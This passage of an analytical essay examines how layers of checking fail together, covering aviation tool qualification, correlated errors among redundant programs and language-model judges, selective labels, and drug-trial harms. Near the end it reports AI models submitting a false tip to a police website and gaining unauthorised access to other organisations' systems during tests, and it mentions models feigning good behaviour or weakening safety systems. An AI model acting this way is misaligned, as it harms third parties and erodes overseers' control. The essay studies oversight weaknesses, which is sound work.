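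The evidence required for a tool depends on what the tool does and on the worst effect that a failure of the flight software could have. DO-178C assigns the tool a *tool qualification level* (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the work for each level.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool whose output becomes part of the flight software | Tool that checks for errors and also justifies dropping other steps | Tool that only checks for errors |
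|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle column of levels applies when a company uses a tool's results to justify cutting other checks, a case that the drug regulators' examples do not include. Suppose a company replaces a manual review of flight software with an analysis program that searches for a certain kind of error. If a failure of the software could be catastrophic, the program needs TQL-5. If the company also uses the program's clean results to justify cutting some later tests, the requirement rises to TQL-4. The program is no more likely to miss an error than before, but fewer checks remain to catch what it misses. The company may therefore take credit for the program's check a second time if it produces the additional evidence that TQL-4 requires.

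Qualifying a tool at TQL-5 mostly means defining what it must do and testing that it does it, without examining how its makers built it. This is more permissive than Mizrahi's ban on opaque checkers. DO-330 requires far more for a tool that writes the most critical flight software, including evidence about the tool's design and development.

### How much each regime asks about the check

| Regime | What earns the credit | What the company must show about the later check |
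|---|---|---|
| EMA, drug discovery | Poor performance affects only the developer | Nothing |
| FDA, draft drug guidance | Other evidence on the same question | What the other evidence is, with no minimum sample or accuracy |
| FDA, device production software | A qualified person checks the materials | The reasoning behind the risk rating |
| ISO 26262 | Steps that would prevent or detect the tool's errors | An argument that those steps would work, with doubtful cases rated conservatively |
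| DO-178C | Verification of the tool's output | Records that the verification met the standard's objectives |

No regime in the table sets a maximum miss rate for the check. Aviation comes closest, because DO-178C requires companies to measure how much of the software their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Even this measures how thorough the tests are but not how many errors they miss. For example, tests can run every line of a program without revealing that the engineers wrote the wrong requirement.

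The EMA can reasonably ask nothing about the later check in drug discovery, because the law requires the trials and the regulator sees the results. The vial and restocking examples are more worrying because the manufacturer runs the check itself. It could pick a sample too small to find a common fault, or give the storeroom job to someone with no time to read labels, and still get the lower rating with the same description of its process.

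The FDA encourages companies to discuss their model risk with it early, so its staff could ask for the missing numbers case by case. For the vials, they would need the size of the sample and the smallest share of faulty vials that the manufacturer wants to detect. They could then calculate how often the sample would miss the fault.

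## How layers of checking combine, and why they fail together

The manufacturer in the FDA's vial example checks its product twice, first with a camera and then by measuring a sample. People who oversee AI often do something similar, having a second model review the first model's output and a person read whatever passes. If each of two checks misses one error in ten, the pair could miss anything from zero to one in ten, depending on how often both miss the same error. The two miss rates alone don't determine the figure, so we can't multiply them to get one in a hundred.

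### Slices of cheese

Engineers use the term *defence in depth* for a set of protections arranged so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. The nuclear industry is the usual example. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) says that nuclear safety requires power plants that run very reliably, and also surveillance and emergency plans for when something goes wrong anyway. The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, set out in a 2000 paper, represents each protection as a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

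Dung and Mai use arithmetic to show the appeal of combining protections. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent. But if they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together one time in ten, and a single protection that fails one time in a hundred would be safer than all ten.

For two checks in a row, this rule always holds:

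chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses what the first missed

People who multiply the two miss rates assume that the second check is as good at catching errors the first check missed as it is at catching errors in general. One reason it may not be is a *common-cause failure*, in which several checks fail together for one shared reason. For example, two alarms on the same power supply both fail in a power cut. Separate power supplies would fix that, but checks that share no parts can still fail together.

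### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output, but their mathematics applies equally well to checkers.

Let x be a wrong output and θ(x) the probability that a randomly chosen checker misses it. θ(x) is close to 0 for a glaring error and close to 1 for an error that fools nearly everyone. A checker's miss rate is the mean of θ over the wrong outputs that reach it.

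Now choose two checkers at random and keep them apart. On a given error x, neither affects the other, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Over all errors, the chance that both miss is therefore the mean of θ². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which gives:

chance that both miss = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so on average two such checkers do no better than that, and they do worse unless every error is equally hard to spot. When one checker misses an error, the error is probably a hard one, so the second checker is more likely to miss it too.

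Suppose that a checker's chance of missing an error, θ, is 0.5 for the 10% of wrong outputs that are hard and 0 for the rest. Each checker then misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of errors. If their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss 0.05² = 0.25% of errors. They actually both miss 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of θ. The second checker would catch 95% of errors if it worked alone, but it catches only half of those that the first one misses.

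| Number of checkers | Errors that all of them miss, if independent | Errors that all of them actually miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |

If the same 5% of errors were invisible to all of these checkers and the rest were easy to catch, each checker would again miss 5%, and adding more checkers like them would not catch any more errors. Testing each checker separately could not distinguish this situation from the one in the table.

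Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would cut the failure rate more than 100,000-fold. When some inputs were harder than others, by a spread that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, the vote cut it only about 100-fold.

Adding voters also makes a majority vote more likely to miss an error wherever θ is above 0.5. If each checker has a 60% chance of missing an error, a majority of three has a 65% chance of missing it, and a majority of five has a 68% chance. An overseer can avoid this by letting any one checker reject an output, but this causes more false alarms. Three independent checkers that each wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs will together reject 14% of them.

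A better remedy is to use checkers of different kinds. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension of the theory in which teams must use different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two, which can be negative, replaces the variance. For example, if half of all errors are numerical and half are logical, a checker that misses 20% of the numerical errors and no logical ones has a miss rate of 10%, as does a checker that does the reverse. If their misses were independent, 1% of errors would get past both checkers, but none do.

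A check can therefore be worth more as a second layer than its own miss rate suggests. Suppose the overseer in the table's example replaces the second checker with one of a different kind that misses 20% of hard errors and 20% of easy ones. On its own, the new checker misses four times as many errors as the one it replaced. But the pair now misses 5% × 20% = 1% of errors, down from 2.5%.

Keeping checkers different may be hard. Popov and Littlewood point out that when developers run two programs side by side and fix the faults this exposes, both become more reliable but also more alike. Developers who tune two AI reviewers on the same set of known errors might run into the same problem.

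### Twenty-seven missile programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests, which were different for each program.

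They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

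The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of the two. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. A common background doesn't seem to explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities. They suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

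Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the students' programs were small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also had a rival result from a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

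Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested independence statistically. A NASA-led group did, using 20 programs from four universities and development methods close to those the critics recommended. It also found that the failures were dependent.

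Knight and Leveson are much more convincing than their critics on whether independence can be assumed. The critics' objection about scale is stronger. We can't tell from programs of a few hundred lines how strongly failures would be linked in a full flight-control system, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs.

### Language models that make the same mistake

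The old debate is relevant again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, people have started experimenting with this. Asking a second model to check the first is just as easy, but the second model may have learned from much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share wrong answers, using records from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

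Models from the same company agreed more often, as expected. More surprisingly, pairs of accurate models shared more errors than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A second opinion from a rival company's best model may therefore be less independent than an overseer assumes.

These rates matter for AI review because a model that marks an answer by comparing it with its own misses an error exactly when it has made the same one. Suppose a reviewing model also gets wrong 40% of the questions that another model fails, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The reviewer then misses 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the other model's errors. If their wrong answers matched only as often as chance predicts, it would miss about 13%. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves,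 especially ones from the same company. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors against known answers, separately for each model it marks.

Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but on a test with four options per question, 15 people guessing at random would include at least one correct guess about 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers but voting cannot extract them is therefore too generous.

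The tests themselves cause some of the measured agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes some such agreement to flawed questions. Multiple-choice tests also limit how a model can be wrong, so agreement rates might be quite different for reviews of long documents or code.

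A model may also favour an output because the model wrote it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this kind of bias and could make it worse. This bias is different from overlooking an error, but it also makes a model a poor judge of whether its own draft is good enough.

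### Techniques with the same weak points

AI developers also rely on layers earlier, when they train a system to behave as they intend. Dung and Mai examined seven of these *alignment techniques* and judged which of seven general conditions could make each fail.

Three of the techniques take few resources to add to current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely; in a variant, another AI system gives the ratings. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, each could fail if the system learned early on to feign good behaviour, or if judging an output turned out to be nearly as hard as producing it. Later review by a person or model also depends on judging being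 easier than producing, so it could miss the same errors that training failed to remove.

Other pairs of techniques share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that debate could expose a system that was feigning good behaviour, while representation engineering might not, and that representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. The main weakness they share is that a system may carry the wrong lesson from its training into new situations. But when Dung and Mai wrote, they knew of no highly capable general system that developers had trained by debate.

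All of this is theoretical judgement, which Dung and Mai call exploratory. For about an eighth of their entries, they either reach no clear verdict or contradict themselves. For example, they warn in the text that a technique called iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion between systems, but they mark it as open to neither in their summary table. A list of shared weaknesses also can't show how often layers will fail together, because that depends on how often each condition arises.

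### More guards, less care

So far we have assumed that each checker works as carefully alongside others as it would alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about the pressure to put more guards at American nuclear facilities after 11 September 2001. He argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. One of them might be working for the attackers and could defeat the other protections from inside. Guards might also shirk because they expected their colleagues to stay alert, and an organisation that felt safer might take bigger risks.

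Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second check even if the two checks are independent. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers would together miss 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, and the organisation pays a second salary for almost no gain. If each misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

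How often this happens is an open question. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Such a simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how much real guards shirk.

Sagan's third mechanism, taking bigger risks because of extra protection, is close to what regulators do on purpose when they give credit for a later check. A developer does less testing because a reviewer will read the output. The reviewer reads less closely because they assume the developer tested it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it, also makes the reviewer less careful. Any miss rate measured before these changes is then out of date.

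Protections can also weaken before anyone needs them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers describe how one model could weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff relied on AI too much, and leave gaps for a later model to exploit.

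### What a dependent layer is worth

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, extra versions of a program reduced failures, but by less than independence would predict. A single program failed on average seven times in 10,000, and a majority vote among three failed four times in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. The 17-fold improvement is still a large gain from two extra programs, as long as nobody has been promised the larger improvement that independence predicts.

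Dependent checks are also useful when they disagree, even if nobody can tell which is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between them turned the lights red. Holding back an AI output is often just as safe, although someone then has to settle the disagreement. The method fails when both checks make the same mistake, because there is then no disagreement to detect.

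To find out what a second check adds, an overseer can run both checks on the same set of typical, known errors and count those that both miss. With 200 known errors, the pair in the table would both miss an average of five, whereas independence predicts an average of 0.5. This approach doesn't help with claims of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the levels that life-critical software needs. To support a claim that two checks both miss fewer than one error in a million, an overseer would need to run them on about three million known errors and find none that both miss.

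The danger is in treating a dependent layer as if it were independent. Suppose an AI system is wrong 20% of the time and one checker misses 5% of its errors, so 1% of all outputs are wrong and get through. Adding the second checker from the table cuts this to 0.5%, which means the pair misses 2.5% of errors. Suppose a manager assumes the checkers are independent, believes the pair misses only 0.25% of errors, and therefore accepts a cheaper system that is wrong 80% of the time. The manager expects 0.2% of outputs to be wrong and get through, but the actual figure is 2%, twice the rate for the better system with one checker.

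## Errors that later checks never see, and harm that comes before them

A second checker helps only with the outputs that reach it. An AI system that screens candidates passes on the ones it rates highly and drops the rest. Later tests reveal which candidates it wrongly approved, but usually nobody tests the ones it dropped, so its wrong rejections go undetected.

### The missing labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A *label* is the true outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which ones anyone sees. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases them.

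In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem in graduate school, while advising a company that wanted AI to help it make small loans. Loan officers had made all the past decisions. If an officer had granted a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which decision was right. But if an officer had refused a loan that the system would have granted, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made.

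Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 candidates, of whom 200 would succeed if somebody tried them:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total | Does anyone observe the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes on | 80 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| AI rejects | 120 | 780 | 900 | No |

The test results show that 80% of the candidates the system sent for testing were good. That figure would be the same whether the rejected candidates included no good ones or 900. The system actually rejected 120 of the 200 good candidates, or 60%.

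An excellent test can therefore miss most of a system's mistakes. This system made 140 of them, 20 wrong approvals and 120 wrong rejections. If the test catches 18 of the wrong approvals, its miss rate is 10% on what it examines. But 122 of the 140 errors get through, so the miss rate for the system as a whole is 87%. (If a wrong rejection does more or less harm than a wrong approval, the two need separate sums.)

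Rewarding a higher measured success rate can increase the number of good candidates that the system throws away and later checks never see. If developers set a stricter threshold so that the system passes on only 50 candidates, 45 of them good, the measured success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of good candidates thrown away also rises, from 120 to 155.

Estimates of the missing outcomes can be wrong if they are based only on the recorded ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair an algorithm was for applicants in general. One reason is that a loan officer who approves somebody with a poor credit record may know something that isn't in the file, such as a new job. That person's repayments are then a poor guide to how people with the same record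 whom the officer turned down would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors produces misleading evaluations.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when the records contain all the relevant information. A common correction gives extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones. If the system rejects every case of a certain kind, there are no accepted cases of that kind to reweight. If developers then retrain the system only on cases it accepted, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution, it may keep rejecting that kind of case indefinitely.

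D'Amour also points out that defaults cost the lender money, whereas wrong rejections, which nobody observes, mainly hurt the applicants. So the lender, which holds the data, has little financial reason to look for these errors, at least until it runs short of good customers.

### Is a rejection a final decision?

Krishnan and colleagues' algorithms designed more than 36 million molecules, and chemists made 24. Some of the others would probably have worked. No further test followed a rejection, so each one was a final decision by the definition used here. A wrong rejection did little harm, though, because there were plenty of other candidates and anyone can return to the rejected designs. Researchers do sometimes return to a discarded drug. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reconsiders one whose first trial in people was a disaster.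 A wrong rejection would matter much more for a disease with only a handful of candidates.

When software rejects a job applicant, the rejection is final for that job, even if the employer thinks of the software as only drawing up a shortlist. The applicant never starts a probation period that could show the software was wrong. The output is provisional only for the people on the shortlist, who still have to be interviewed. The rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but if the next employer uses the same software, the second screening is hardly an independent check.

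Whether a radiologist also reads a scan that AI marks as normal depends on the clinic. Some screening trials keep that reading, which makes the AI's result provisional. Without it, the patient goes home and the result is a final decision, much like the one in the FDA's example of a model that picks which trial participants can leave hospital early. A missed tumour may still be found later, because it can keep growing. But by then the patient has lost time, and the miss counts as an error only if somebody connects the diagnosis with the old scan.

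### Testing what the system threw away

An overseer can estimate how many good candidates the system rejects by testing a random sample of the rejects. In the table's example, a sample of 90 would contain about 12 good candidates, and the overseer could usually place the total among all 900 rejects between 60 and 180. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the system rejects many good candidates. The sample requires 90 tests on top of the original 100. It is less useful when wrong rejections are rare. If only nine of the 900 rejects were good, the sample would have a 61% chance of including at least one.

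For scans, those 90 tests would mostly take radiologists' time. A lender whose applicants matched the table's proportions would have to make 90 loans and expect 78 of the borrowers to default, and a court would have to release people it believed to be dangerous. An employer could interview a sample of rejected applicants instead of hiring them, but this would test how well they interview rather than how well they work. A lender could also sample only the applicants just below its cut-off, which would be cheaper, but the lender would learn little about those far below it.

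Some methods can reveal something about rejected cases without testing them. One such method, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction*, uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for those people. A single AI system that applied one cut-off to everybody would remove the variation that the method needs.

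D'Amour describes another approach, which uses a randomised trial and comes from a paper by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers who work alone and 1,000 to officers with AI advice. Both groups of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If the advised officers lend to 520 people who repay and the others to 500, the officers working alone must have refused about 20 more good applicants. The lender learns this without lending to anyone its officers consider a bad risk. It does not learn how many good applicants each group of officers refused in total.

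The trial also can't give an exact score to an AI system that would decide alone. Suppose such a system would lend to 50 out of 1,000 applicants whom the officers refused. The system makes 50 more mistakes than the officers on these people if all 50 would default, and 50 fewer if all 50 would repay. The difference in error rates could therefore lie anywhere within a range of ten percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow the range by using the records of both groups of officers, but they can't get an exact figure without further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range in some cases where the human decision-maker knew things that aren't in the records.

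### Two first trials

Some tests reveal errors by harming people. AI did not design the drugs in the two best-known cases, but AI-designed drugs have to go through the same kind of trial.

TGN1412 was an antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases that worked by strongly activating immune cells called T cells. Its developer, TeGenero, had collected extensive laboratory and animal results before six healthy men received the drug at a London hospital on 13 March 2006. Within minutes of the first infusion, they began to fall severely ill with a *cytokine storm*, a massive release of the molecules immune cells use as signals. Some suffered permanent injury, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering.

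*TGN1412*, a review of the case, notes that monkeys in earlier tests had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that the drug had been tested too little on human cells. The developers had set the starting dose at a fraction of the amount predicted to be harmless, but even that dose proved dangerous. Scientists later pointed to differences between humans and monkeys in CD28, the protein the drug targets.

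The second drug, BIA 10-2474, was developed by the Portuguese company Bial for pain, anxiety and other conditions. It blocks the enzyme FAAH. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016) recount its trial in Rennes, France, in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. In the next phase, others took daily doses for five or six days, and six of them had serious adverse events. One died, and others suffered severe brain damage.

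Reviews disagree about how much warning the animal studies gave. *Beyond Body Weight* describes the drug as adequately tolerated in animals and attributes the injuries to its effects on enzymes other than FAAH. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that several animals died as researchers raised the dose to find the highest tolerable one, and that some showed weakness and poor coordination even below toxic doses. Deaths are not surprising in such a study, but the poor coordination is harder to dismiss, at least in hindsight, because the drug later injured people's brains.

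After the London trial, recommendations from an expert group under Gordon Duff considerably changed how companies run first trials in people. Regulators also issued a guideline and later updated it, as *Identification of Novel Modalities Through Bibliometric Analysis* records. The EMA's 2007 guideline asked developers of high-risk drugs to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, not just the dose animals tolerated, and to leave time between dosing the first participants. The 2017 revision, which followed the Rennes trial, gave more attention to repeated doses and rules for stopping.

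Both trials exposed the danger before the drug reached patients, so neither missed the error. In the formula p(mH + k), the whole loss came from k, the harm from testing a wrong output. A more accurate trial would not have reduced that loss. Only a lower error rate before the trial or a safer trial could have. A company therefore can't justify cutting back on cell and animal tests by pointing out that a trial in people will follow.

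Staging a trial can reduce the number of people harmed, but the time it adds depends on how fast the harm appears. In the TGN1412 trial, a one-day gap between volunteers would have added five days for a group of six, and might have limited the injuries to one person instead of six. In the Rennes trial, the harm appeared only after days of repeated doses. Putting six people through a six-day course one at a time takes 36 days instead of six at every dose level, and it doesn't protect the first person.

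The Rennes trial also led to the rejection of other drugs. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that all other trials of drugs that block FAAH abruptly stopped. Nearly 18 months later, the FDA and EMA concluded that the toxicity was specific to BIA 10-2474. Trials slowly resumed, but many of the paused trials never finished, according to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*. Some of those drugs might have proved useless anyway, since later trials of the class in post-traumatic stress disorder and depression missed their main goals.

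### A false tip in the spam folder

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The message was written as if by a possible witness who had seen someone matching a description in the area. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Hutchinson's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

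The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a homicide detective. The check worked if judged by its miss rate, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and took another nine days to tell the police, who had known nothing about it. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, though by those dates it was nearly twelve weeks.

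A filter that discards bad outputs without telling anyone protects only the people who use it. Anthropic learned nothing from the spam folder in July, so the same set-up could have kept sending false reports to websites with weaker filters. A system that produced one such report a day would have sent 72 before its developer noticed the first. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam, so we don't know whether the next one would have gone there too.

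Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair for the tip. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a better safeguard than relying on other people's spam filters.

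Selective checking caused a longer delay in another case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

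Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan. A scan that missed 30% of such incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four.

### When the correct output is the danger

Designs for dangerous pathogens or chemical weapons differ from all of these cases because the harm comes mainly from outputs that are right, not wrong. A working design is a hazard as soon as the wrong person has it, while one that doesn't work may do little damage. If p is the probability that a design is wrong and H is the expected harm from releasing a working one, the loss per design is closer to (1 − p)H than to pH, so a more accurate AI system is more dangerous. A later test doesn't make releasing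 the design safer, because confirming that it works makes it more useful to an attacker, who may run the test in private.

Safeguards therefore have to operate before the output leaves the system. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced security measures to make the model harder to steal and others to limit its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a statement quoted in *Claude 4 You*, the company said these measures should lead Claude to refuse queries only on a very narrow set of topics.

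Such safeguards also make wrong rejections, as when a model refuses a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. Nobody should measure how often this happens by answering a random sample of the refused requests to see what people do with the answers. Reviewers can read a sample of the requests instead, but they will often have to guess what the person asking intended.

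## What trials and experiments can and cannot catch

A test that reaches every output and harms nobody can still give a wrong result. A trial may pass a useless drug by chance or fail an effective one.

### What a positive result is worth

The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects a real effect. Its *false-positive rate* is the probability that it reports an effect when none exists. When a study is used to check hypotheses, the false-positive rate is therefore the miss rate, m. Researchers often aim for 80% power and accept a false-positive rate of 5%.

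Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The studies confirm 80 of the true ones and also pass 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results (64%) are true. Now suppose an AI system supplies 10,000 hypotheses, but still only 100 true ones:

| Hypotheses tested | True ones among them | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
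| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Ten times as much testing found no more true hypotheses. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had been true, the share would have stayed at 64%, so it fell because the error rate p rose from 90% to 99%, not because more hypotheses were tested.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this reasoning to argue that the title's claim holds for most kinds of research. In terms of the error rate, the formula is:

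share of positive results that are true = power × (1 − p) / [power × (1 − p) + m × p]

One of Ioannidis's examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that are associated with schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the 5% threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. That is 12 times the chance for a variant picked at random, but the apparent link is still almost certainly false. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of real gene studies from that period. Of 166 reported links between genes and diseases that had been studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

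Ioannidis also accounts for *bias*, meaning any fault in design, analysis or reporting that turns a negative result into a positive one. If bias does this to 10% of the results that should have been negative, the 64% in the table falls to 39% and the 14% to 5%.

In a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they called the original paper's proof partly circular, because its model gives studies so little weight that even several combined can provide only modest evidence. In a reply under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that the equations accept any threshold, not just 5%, and that the share of true findings in the worked examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. The higher figure was for large, well-run randomised trials of treatments that had an even chance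 of working. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that the model also simplifies by sorting hypotheses into true and false. A drug that lowers blood pressure by a trivial amount is hard to put in either group.

These objections weaken the claim that *most* findings are false more than they weaken the formula. Ioannidis's point about thresholds suggests making them stricter. If the researchers in the table's second row accepted a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, about 10 false hypotheses would pass instead of 495, and 89% of the positive results would be true. Each study would need a little over twice as many participants to keep the power at 80%. But a stricter threshold does very little about bias. With the same 10% bias as before, only about 8% of the positive results would be true even at the 0.1% threshold.

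### Better screens or more candidates

Drug companies had trouble with large numbers of poor candidates long before AI designed molecules. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein later became ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

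*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) defines a screen's *predictive validity* as the correlation between its scores and a later, more definitive measure, such as success in patients. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and 0 means the scores don't help predict the later measure. In the paper's model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can matter more than a tenfold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates a company screens.

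Suppose, for example, that scores and true quality both follow bell curves, as in Scannell and Bosley's model, and that the company develops only the top scorer. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Screening 10,000 candidates raises this to 1.9, but so does screening the original 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6. The tenfold increase in candidates raises the top score only from about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.9 on average, and the correlation determines what fraction of that advantage carries over to true quality.

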